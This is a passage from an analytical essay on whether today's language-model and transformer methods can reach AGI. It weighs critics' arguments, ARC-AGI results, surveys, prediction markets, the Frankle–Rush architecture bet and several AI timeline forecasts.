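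A reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong post, also pointed out that continual learning can be a property of a whole system. The model at its centre may not need to change if the software around it keeps good enough records. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought many of the obstacles could be overcome quickly and that a decade seemed far too long. Karpathy has since become more impressed with agents. In a later interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, he said that something had "flipped" in December and that he now delegated most of his programming to them. This is compatible with his original complaint, since an agent can be very useful without remembering earlier work.

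### Why models need so much data

A child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, at least 100,000 times as much text. The model has stored far more facts than a 13-year-old knows, but Sutskever thinks the child has a deeper understanding of what they know and avoids mistakes that models still make.

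LeCun counts differently. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. Two eyes therefore deliver

58 million × 2 million ≈ 10^14 bytes

which is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the same sum suggests that children don't learn from so little after all. Counting bytes is also a poor way to measure useful information, since one moment's view is nearly the same as the next. People who are blind from birth receive none of these bytes and still develop ordinary human intelligence.

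Sutskever grants that evolution may have given people a large head start in vision and movement, which would partly explain why teenagers learn to drive so quickly. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are better tests, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. People still learn them from far fewer examples than models need, and Sutskever infers that people have a better learning algorithm. He says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them, so outsiders have little to assess.

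Part of the difference comes from gradient descent. It changes the weights only slightly after each example, partly to avoid the interference that causes forgetting, so a new fact usually has to appear many times. Reasoning training adds another source of waste. A model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single grade, and training then spreads that grade over every step. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the average is

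−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

per attempt. In pretraining, by contrast, every token supplies its own correction.

A value function estimates, partway through an attempt, how well the attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. Sutskever expects value functions to make reasoning training more efficient, but he says a model could learn the same things without them, only more slowly.

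Needing more data is a disadvantage, but it limits what a method can learn only where no one can supply enough. Sutton and Javed argue that the supply will fall short almost everywhere, because the world is vastly more complex than any model or simulation of it. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Human experts would have to work out what synthetic data should contain before it could teach the drone to fly. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, answered that several self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they differed from real roads.

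That reply makes the problem one of labour, which is a serious obstacle while each new skill needs its own team of engineers but much less serious if AI systems can do the engineers' work. Even LeCun accepts that programming is one of the things language models do best, so their inability to collect their own data may matter less than Sutton expects. But nobody can build a simulator of something nobody understands, and much of science studies things that are not yet understood.

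### How small errors add up

Another argument against language models is that they write one token at a time and can't take any of them back. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* gives it as part of LeCun's case that their errors accumulate exponentially. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is

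(1 − e)^n

A system that gets 99% of steps right will get 100 in a row right only 37% of the time, and 1,000 in a row about once in 23,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of a task. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of success falls to half after 69 steps, and with a 0.1% error rate, it takes 693. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes feasible tasks ten times as long, so steady improvements in reliability would produce the kind of exponential growth that METR has measured.

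The formula also assumes that nobody ever fixes a mistake. Suppose instead that a system introduces an error with probability e at each step and, whenever there is one, repairs it with probability r. Over a long task, the chance that the work is in order at any given moment approaches

r/(r + e)

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and a 20% chance of fixing an existing one, its chance of being on track levels off at about 95%, however long the task is. Programmers work this way: they make mistakes constantly, but they run tests and fix what fails. Reasoning models also correct themselves, which helps explain how they can reach the right answer to a hard problem after writing tens of thousands of tokens.

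For this to work, the system has to notice its errors and be able to undo them, which an agent can do by restoring an earlier version of a program but can't do with an email it has sent. The repair also has to be better than what it replaces, or more steps won't help. Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug, getting a second bug, and then getting the first one back when he complained about the second.

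In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the accuracy of leading reasoning models fell to zero as they added disks, and Marcus built his case that year around this result. But small error rates compound over long solutions. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks, so a system that got 99.9% of moves right would finish the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. A collapse on long puzzles is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't understand the rules.

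Later that year Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They divided the work into single moves and had the models vote on each one until an answer was far enough ahead. The mathematics explains why this works. If each vote is right 99% of the time and voting stops when one of two answers leads by four, the wrong answer wins with probability

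1/(1 + 99^4) ≈ 1 in 96 million

which gives a 99% chance of completing all the moves, at a cost of about four votes each. This assumes that the votes err independently. Most real tasks also don't divide into a million small steps that somebody has specified in advance.

### A limit that researchers proved and developers removed

At least one limit of transformers is a mathematical theorem. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at once. A longer input means more work within each layer, but no additional layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers at once can therefore solve only problems within a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. (The proof assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision.)

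Suppose someone repeatedly swaps two of five numbered cups, and the task is to determine where every cup ends up. The simplest method is to follow the swaps one by one. Combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, is faster, but a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Complexity theorists believe, though they haven't proved it, that no circuit of fixed depth can solve this problem for sequences of every length. If they are right, every transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps will fail at some length, no matter how much data it was trained on.

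If the transformer writes down the positions of the cups after each swap, it needs only the previous line and the next swap to produce each new line, so the work per line is small and constant. Each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers, so the number of consecutive operations grows with the length of the text. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that tasks like the cup task can be solved with a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which theorists commonly treat as the problems computers can solve efficiently.

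This limit was real, but developers removed it without replacing the transformer. Researchers showed in 2022 that language models did better on many problems when prompted to write out their steps, and reasoning training later made this routine. A critic who proved the limit in 2021 would have been right about every language model that answered immediately, but wrong to conclude that transformers could never track the cups.

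The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't guarantee that training will find them. LeCun accepts that writing out steps helps but calls it "a very, very inefficient way" of getting transformers to approach reasoning. He thinks real reasoning is a search through the possible consequences of actions. He may be right, but his objection is then that transformers reason inefficiently, not that they can't reason, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling quickly.

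### ARC-AGI as a test of a stated limit

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle in the test he published with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

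For years the puzzles were easy for people and very hard for language models, which seemed to confirm Chollet's view. Then the scores rose.

| Version | What it was built to test | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Inferring a new rule from a few examples | GPT-4o, 2024: 5% | o3, December 2024: 76% and 88%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026: 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Combining several rules, or applying them according to context | o3, 2025: about 3% | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025: 54%; Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 85% |
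| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Working out the aim and rules of unfamiliar games without instructions | Best model at release: 0.5% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026: 30%; GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 63% |

OpenAI's o3 used 172 times as much compute for its higher score on ARC-AGI-1 as for its lower one. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could score 98% for only about 52 cents per puzzle.

GPT-6 Astra also has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 from the same day, obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the history it can still see. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness used for every developer and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. OpenAI cites the higher score as evidence that Astra has mastered the test, while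 the foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other models.

The lower score is better for ranking models, but the gap between the two scores is more relevant to the dispute about continual learning. The same model scored 37 points higher with software that handled its record of the game differently. So, at least in short games, much of what looked like the model's inability to learn from experience was due to software that handled its record poorly, as the reader on LessWrong had suggested.

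Chollet revised his assessment after the first jump, calling o3 a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks but not AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. The foundation likewise doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. By Chollet's standard, AGI will have arrived when nobody can still design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new version of the test showed that such tasks could still be designed, but systems scored well on each version sooner than on the one before. It took five years for a system to approach 90% on ARC-AGI-1, 11 months for one to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months for one to pass 60% on ARC-AGI-3.

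Sutskever's account of benchmarks suggests a less flattering explanation for such scores. He thinks laboratories often take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on when they choose what to include in reinforcement learning. Hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorising the answers but don't stop developers from giving it practice on similar ones. OpenAI, for example, included many of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles in o3's training. Practice probably explains part of the improvement. Still, Chollet built the test so that practice would help little, and a method that couldn't adapt to new puzzles at all should have kept failing.

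### Whether it is still the same method

The language models Chollet criticised were trained to predict text and answered immediately. The systems that later passed his tests were also trained to reason, wrote out long chains of steps and sometimes used tools. The critics can reasonably say that the models they criticised did fail, and that developers built a different kind of system.

Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect using a neural network to guide a search through possible solutions, which is close to what he had recommended. Marcus made a similar claim in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). These systems can write and run a program, and the software that runs it follows exact symbolic rules. A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with ten lines of code uses a symbolic tool to avoid compounding errors.

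Whether Marcus was right depends on what he predicted. If he meant that neural networks need access to symbolic tools, as people need calculators, then he was right, and the industry has already adopted his remedy. But a network that learned to write its own programs is very different from a system whose symbolic part engineers design by hand. If any use of a computer counts as neurosymbolic AI, then no success by a language model with tools could count against his prediction.

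Reasoning training also answers part of Sutton's complaint about imitation, at least for tasks that a program can check, because it gives a model something like a goal and lets it learn from its own attempts. The rest of his complaint still applies, because the model stops learning when the laboratory releases it.

These disputes are easier to settle if we specify which level of the method would change. Reasoning training and tools changed only the recipe, while JEPA or Sutton's continual learner would replace the large language model. Of the critics here, only Marcus and Sublime doubt deep neural networks themselves, and Marcus would still use them. The others give reasons to doubt that language models are enough for human-level AI, but they assume in their own plans that deep learning will persist.

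### Which claims could turn out to be wrong

A claim that the method has a ceiling needs to give a level or date, and few of the critics do. Patel, the most specific of them, wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025 that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Cursor's regular updates come close to the first prediction, though Cursor learns from its users collectively. The second will be wrong if a model learns a job as well as a person does before about 2030.

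LeCun said at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. A language model that reached it before April 2031 would prove him wrong. His claim about physical tasks is easier to test soon. If a robot controlled mainly by a language model could do housework in an unfamiliar home, it would be hard to maintain that such models can't predict the consequences of actions. Sutton hopes to demonstrate a much better form of continual deep learning in the next couple of years. If he succeeds, he will have strong evidence for his alternative, but a failure would be little evidence on whether language models are enough.

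Sutskever's forecast is much harder to check. He expects a system that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years, but he gives no date for the present approach to stall. He also thinks companies could still earn "stupendous revenue" after it stalls, so commercial success wouldn't be evidence against his forecast. A better test would be to give a model and a group of people the same small amount of material on an unfamiliar subject and compare how well they handle problems the material doesn't cover.

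The evidence has gone against the claims about compounding errors and new puzzles, at least in the forms that would have stopped progress by now. The claims about continual learning and data remain unsettled. No public result shows a model that keeps learning from one person's work for months without forgetting, or that masters a new field from as few examples as a good student needs. Nor has anyone shown that transformative AI requires either ability. A laboratory that can afford to train its models on every important task in advance may not need a model that learns quickly, but a laboratory that wants a model to do research in a field with little data probably will.

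## What surveys, prediction markets and bets say about the method

Many AI researchers share the critics' doubts about today's methods. In a survey published in March 2025, 76% of respondents considered it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people earn points for accurate predictions, the median forecaster later gave a 95% chance that the first AGI would be based on deep learning. Both groups could be right, because "scaling up current approaches" covers much less than "deep learning".

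### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the survey for its panel on the future of AI research. The panel's report, AAAI (2025), has a chapter on AGI and one on the diversity of research approaches. According to the news site The Decoder, 24 experienced researchers worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. Of these, 67% came from academia and 53% from North America. In a summary on LessWrong, Teun van der Weij put the share from companies at 19%.

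The question was about scaling current AI approaches in general, and the 76% combines the answers "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as a judgment of large language models. That changes its meaning, since someone could expect language models to fail but a scaled-up combination of language, video and robotics models to succeed. The question's broader wording is also ambiguous, because reasoning training was new at the time and respondents could have counted it as either a current approach or one of the new ideas that AGI would need.

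The 76% is also a share of people, not a probability. Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of success and someone who gives it 1% both count as doubters. If the doubters gave it 20% on average and everyone else 60% (both invented figures), the average for the whole sample would be about 30%.

A random sample of 475 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so who chose to answer matters more. Assuming that everyone in the sample answered this question, most respondents outside companies had doubts. The share was 70% if all the company employees were doubters and 94% if none were. But we can't tell from the total what researchers at the leading laboratories thought.

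According to The Decoder, the panel saw several weaknesses in current systems, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning, and gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. LeCun, Sutton and Karpathy name largely the same weaknesses.

### The odds for deep learning and for transformers

The 95% is the median forecast on Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* By mid-November 2025, 267 users had answered, and their mean forecast was 84.8%. If every forecast counts equally, the more confident half averaged at least 95%, so the less confident half averaged only about 70 to 75%. A substantial minority evidently thought that the first AGI might be based on something other than deep learning.

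The question is conditional on AGI arriving, so a forecaster who expects AGI to take a century can still be 95% sure that deep learning will produce it. Confidence is easier for people who expect AGI soon, because a replacement has less time to appear. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that AGI arrives before 2036, and is 99% sure that deep learning would produce it in that case but only 85% sure if it arrives later. Their overall answer is about 95%, even though they think deep learning could well lose its lead if AGI takes longer. The 95% therefore can't be used as the probability that deep learning will still lead in 2036.

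Forecasters are much less certain about the transformer than about deep learning. On Manifold, where users bet play money and the market price serves as a probability, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% on 23 February 2026, down from 51% three weeks earlier. If the Manifold and Metaculus figures are comparable, they imply roughly a 50% chance that the first AGI will use deep learning but not a transformer. That estimate is rough because the two groups of forecasters are different and a small market can move seven points without major news.

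### The bet between Frankle and Rush

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and Rush bet against it. When they explained their positions, Frankle was chief scientist of MosaicML, a company that helped customers train their own models. Rush was a professor at Cornell Tech who also worked for Hugging Face, a company known for its library of transformers.

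Rush told Chris Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that the idea for the bet came partly from a talk he was writing about how transformers had changed in five years. He had concluded that nothing important about the core had changed, because the innovations were in data, pretraining and various extensions, and code written in 2017 would still look familiar. He wondered whether this would be true for another five years. He was also interested in S4, a state-space model and a forerunner of Mamba, which was doing well on some tasks. He took his side of the bet because he wanted to believe that somebody like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 in a laboratory with a fairly small budget, could invent something radically new.

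But Rush already expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so he thought developers wouldn't risk major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also expected chipmakers to build support for transformers into their hardware, which would make alternatives harder to explore. He called the wager as much about "the sociology of science" as about language processing. Potts pointed out that cheaper training would help Rush's side, because more people could then try new designs, and Rush agreed.

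Frankle's reasons were mostly historical. In Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, a podcast from May 2023, he denied that he was betting against the trend. He argued that recurrent networks had lasted for decades and were still in use, and that vision transformers had not yet replaced convolutional networks. Fundamental improvements in architecture were "really hard to come by", and since the transformer had already lasted six years, he saw no reason it shouldn't last another four. His reasoning is close to a Lindy estimate. In October 2022, when Rush spoke to Potts, the formula with a = 1 gave transformers a 56% chance of leading until the deadline, but both men thought the chance was higher.

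Frankle hadn't changed his mind when he spoke to Jacob Effron (2024) in *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle*, an interview whose full title describes new architectures as unlikely. According to an automated summary by TubeGraph, he also said transformers might lead only because the field focused on them. That would be lock-in, which is also Rush's explanation. If Frankle wins the bet, it would therefore show which architecture lasted, but not whether it was the best one available.

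With only weeks left, Rush is very likely to lose the bet. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* said in 2026 that every major large language model was built on the transformer, but added that transformers were "starting to show their age". Startups are working on alternatives, and *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed many attempts to make attention more efficient or replace it. None has taken the lead in most language benchmarks. Rush's best remaining chance of winning is a disagreement about what counts as a transformer.

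### Why Metaculus and Manifold disagree

Forecasters have put very different odds on nearly the same proposition. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98%, with 19 forecasters. In April 2026, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the bet itself, stood at 64%. The different dates don't explain the gap, because in August 2025 Metaculus stood at 92% and Manifold at 56%. Both probabilities rose as the deadline approached.

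It is hard to read Manifold's price as a forecast that something will replace the transformer. On 19 April 2026 a little over eight months remained. If the missing 36% were entirely the risk of replacement, that risk would be equivalent to 47% a year, whereas the Lindy estimate for a nine-year-old method is about 11%. A second market, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, gave only 16% in February 2026 despite its later deadline. That market covers images and other data as well as text, so transformers could in principle lose the lead in language without losing it overall, but this seems too unlikely to explain the difference. (Almost nobody had traded in the second market, so its 16% isn't worth much either.)

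Uncertainty about the terms is a better explanation. One trader complained that the page linked from the market gave no details. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, and was told that combinations would count if the added parts weren't breakthroughs on their own. A trader who had asked Rush about mixtures of experts said Rush would accept them as transformers if the experts were transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually removing noise, Rush said he would have to discuss it with Frankle. Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla said on Latent Space that the bet depended largely on what counts as attention, and Frankle joked that even a plain, fully connected network was a transformer with very simple attention.

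The market on the first AGI needs a detailed rule to define a transformer clearly. A hybrid qualifies only if attention accounts for more than half of the parameters in the layers that combine information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, but state-space models such as Mamba don't. Under this rule, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which uses linear attention in most of its layers, is a transformer. Nvidia's experimental hybrid of attention and Mamba isn't, even though Mamba and linear attention are closely related. A precise rule makes a market easier to settle, but it can also make the result depend on a distinction with little practical importance.

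Developers can make this worse by keeping their best models' designs secret. If outsiders can't tell how many layers use attention, the AGI market resolves according to the developer's description of the model. Another market, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, resolves doubtful cases in the transformer's favour, because in those cases no rival has clearly surpassed it. The bet's one-sentence proposition has no rule for doubtful cases.

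The price may have stayed low because trading was thin. A trader who was sure Frankle would win could have bought at 64% and made a 56% profit within nine months. In a busy market with real money, enough people would have done this to push the price up. But Manifold used play money, and this market had about 129 traders over its whole life, judging by the page's counters.

The Metaculus figure isn't very precise either. On 3 November 2025, one page showed both the 98% forecast for January 2027 and a 94% forecast for December 2025, from Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020). Unless transformers lost the lead and regained it, they couldn't be more likely to lead in 2027 than in 2025. The earlier question also used the broader term "transformer derived", which should have raised its probability. Different people answered the two questions, and some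 may not have updated their forecasts for a long time. Differences of a few percentage points near the top of the scale therefore mean little, but a gap of more than 30 points needs an explanation, and uncertainty about the terms explains most of it.

### How the survey and the forecasts can both be right

In 2016, someone could have doubted that scaling up the methods of the day would ever produce a program that could write good software. They would probably have been right, since researchers first had to invent the transformer, large-scale text pretraining and reasoning training. Someone else who gave a 95% chance that year that the first such program would be based on deep learning would also have been right.

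Someone could give a 30% chance that AGI will come from scaling the approaches of 2025, a 65% chance that it will come from deep learning with important new ideas, and a 5% chance that it will come from something else. They would answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question about scaling and 95% to Metaculus's question about deep learning. LeCun and several other critics of language models hold views of this kind.

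This also limits what either result can show about the next decade. The survey is evidence that current approaches are insufficient, provided that "current approaches" excludes whatever new ideas turn out to be necessary. It isn't evidence that progress will stop, because researchers may find those ideas while current approaches are still improving. The Metaculus result supports the view that deep learning will persist until AGI arrives, but it is compatible with a long plateau before then.

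### How far to trust these judgements

AAAI's respondents know the technical problems well, but nobody rewards them for being right about AGI. Academics may also value new ideas more than scaling, partly because few universities can afford large training runs. Rush admitted that researchers like him may prize models and architectures too much. Employees of the leading laboratories know more about what scaling achieves but also have more reason to hope it keeps working, so including more of them might have made the sample better informed but no more neutral.

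Experts have a poor record of predicting changes of method, at least where they made clear forecasts. Domingos expected the 2020s to bring a new dominant technique, and the Stanford panel of 2021 thought deep learning's dominance might be ending. The three deep learning pioneers who disagreed with the panel that year did better, but they were defending their own life's work. These few well-known forecasts may not be typical of the field.

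Someone can also correctly predict that a method will last but misjudge its progress. Frankle's forecast that the architecture behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 would last has held up well. But he told Latent Space that GPT-2 hadn't seemed very exciting to him and GPT-3 had seemed only slightly better at generating text. He had been "wrong again and again" about whether making such models bigger would make them useful.

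Prediction markets have been right about transformers in at least one short-term case. Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, a market on whether this would happen by the end of 2024, resolved to "no". But anyone who always predicted no change would also have been right, that year and every other year since 2017. Such a record can't show whether forecasters would notice a real change coming, and it is almost no help in judging their forecasts about AGI.

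Questions about AGI also give forecasters little reason to be careful. Manifold will cancel its market on the first AGI's architecture if AGI hasn't arrived by 2049, so a trader might wait more than 20 years only to get their stake back. Even a trader who was certain of a "yes", bought at 44% and collected ten years later would earn only about 8.5% a year in play money. Forecasters who want to build a reputation can learn and earn more from questions that resolve within months.

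It may be impossible to settle whether current methods are sufficient for AGI, even after AGI exists. In one Manifold market, traders bet on whether transformers will lead to AGI without another breakthrough. The market will resolve to "no" if published research and statements by leading researchers and laboratories indicate that new architectures or algorithmic breakthroughs were essential. If the first AGI were a transformer with reasoning training and some form of continual learning, supporters of current methods could call those additions refinements, while critics could call them the breakthroughs they had said were missing.

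## How forecasts of transformative AI use the assumption

People who forecast when transformative AI will arrive rarely say how long today's methods have to last for the forecast to hold. Many don't need the methods to last, because they extrapolate computing power or revenue, which could keep growing through a change of method, or count the years in which nobody has built AGI. But they still have to estimate how much progress transformative AI requires, and that estimate usually relies on an assumption about the method.

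Even a forecast that depends on the present method only requires it to last until transformative AI arrives. If that happens at the end of 2028, the Lindy formula with a = 1 gives transformers an 83% chance of still leading and deep learning an 88% chance. If it takes until the end of 2045, the chances fall to 33% and 42%. Someone with a short timeline therefore has a lot of reason to worry about whether the present method is sufficient to produce transformative AI, but little reason to worry that it will be replaced first.

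### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of the day, and based her answers on biology. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and a person needs about a billion seconds (32 years) to grow up and learn a profession, that much learning takes

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

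At the other extreme, she estimated that evolution had used about 10^41. She put most of her probability on figures in between, which she derived from the computation needed to train a neural network as powerful as a brain. She then projected chip prices, budgets and algorithmic progress to estimate when a developer could afford each amount. Her median date was about 2050.

Her calculation nearly assumes sufficiency, since she gave only about a 10% chance that all her figures were too low. It depends much less on persistence, because she modeled new methods as a steady fall in the compute required, by half every two to three years. A discovery as important as the transformer would only make the requirement fall ahead of schedule. But if deep learning lacks an essential idea, more compute won't supply it, and the calculation doesn't estimate how long researchers would need to find it.

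Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected in 2021 that the brain's use of computation is a poor guide to a machine that works differently. He also pointed out that earlier forecasts based on the same comparison had failed. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues view such forecasts more favorably in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), crediting them with a "surprisingly good track record". One of their reasons is that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the method around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s, while most of their contemporaries probably expected it much later. This praise seems premature, since nobody has built AGI yet.

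Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, later built a model on the same kind of compute estimate that also predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data his model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The anchors remain mostly untested. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the 10^24 operations in the anchor based on a human upbringing and didn't produce transformative AI, but Cotra had given that anchor little weight because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than people.

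### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In a 2021 report, Davidson estimated the chance of AGI without considering how it would be built. He treated every year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, as one attempt to build AGI. By the end of 2026, all 70 attempts had failed. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 72 chance of success in the next year and a 12% chance within ten years.

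The trouble is that the same rule would have given the workshop's participants an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson replaced that one half with a smaller starting probability, p, which he based on how often ambitious research projects succeed. After n failures,

chance of success in the next year = 1/(1/p + n)

Davidson's central value for p was 1/300. After 70 failures, that gives a 1/370 chance, or 0.27%, for the next year and 2.6% over ten years. Starting from 1/100 gives 5.6% over ten years, and starting from 1/1,000 gives 0.9%. He also tried counting growth in research and compute as attempts, which raises the figures because both have grown quickly. His overall estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

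Every approach counts equally in this forecast, so neither the replacement of deep learning nor anything deep learning has achieved would change it. The 70 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of p. The forecast is reasonable as a starting point for someone who then looks at the evidence, which is how Davidson meant it.

### The AI Futures model

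Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Their model uses a trend in what AI can do instead of comparisons with the brain. The December 2025 version extends METR's time horizon until it reaches the level of an "automated coder", an AI that could do all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. In the model, the trend slows if compute and hiring grow more slowly, and speeds up as AI accelerates research. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect the trend to steepen even without these effects, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

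The forecast date depends heavily on how much the trend steepens. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model forecast the automated coder for 2029, but a plain exponential moved the date to 2034. A plain exponential with the faster doubling time seen since reasoning training began gave 2030.

The model has no separate step for finding new methods, so it assumes that METR's trend will account for future discoveries as it did for reasoning training. Kokotajlo wondered whether to give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope instead, but left the question open. In a footnote, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses Lindy's law as a rule of thumb and would not confidently extend the trend for 30 years. The trend was then about six years old, so the rule supports extending it for about another six, to the early 2030s. Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, about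 the limit of that extension.

Kokotajlo takes seriously two of the critics' claims, that models lack continual learning and that they need too much data, but he doubts that either would prevent AI from automating AI research. For example, a company could make up for each copy of a model learning slowly by collecting experience from all of them. He expects that once AI had sped up research, it would soon produce new paradigms, whereas LeCun and Sutton think researchers need a new method before AI can automate research.

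The group's dates have also changed for reasons unrelated to AI progress. The December version of its model put a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before it can fully automate programming, one from slower growth in compute and staff, one from counting the compute that experiments need, and one from new estimates of other quantities. The group says these modelling changes moved its views more than the new evidence did. The builders of any such model may therefore move its median by years without any new development in AI.

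### Erdil's 20 years

Extrapolating revenue avoids having to specify which abilities transformative AI needs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group noted that frontier AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used the same kind of trend but reached a very different date. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance within ten. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States makes up a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He lowered this to $20 trillion because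 poorer countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

He expects it to slow down, as internet companies did. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, reaching $800 billion in 2000, and then grew about a tenth as fast. By 2025 it was still below $10 trillion, which he counts as at most two more doublings after inflation, though his figures would allow nearly three. Growth slowed even though nothing replaced the internet in those years.

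In Erdil's main forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He thinks the exact percentage doesn't matter much, because any slowdown would imply a wait of several decades, but a rough calculation suggests that it does matter. When he wrote, Nvidia's revenue was about $150 billion a year, and $20 trillion is seven doublings from there. If the first doubling takes one year, all seven take about 26 years when the growth rate falls by 30% per doubling, but only about 10 years when it falls by 10%.

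| Fall in the growth rate at each doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (roughly linear growth) | 127 |

A mild slowdown gives 10 to 15 years, so Erdil's conclusion requires a fairly severe one. At least one developer showed no sign of slowing by the summer of 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, though the project expected growth to slow soon and assumed a rate of five- to sevenfold. One company can also grow by taking customers from others, which the whole industry can't do.

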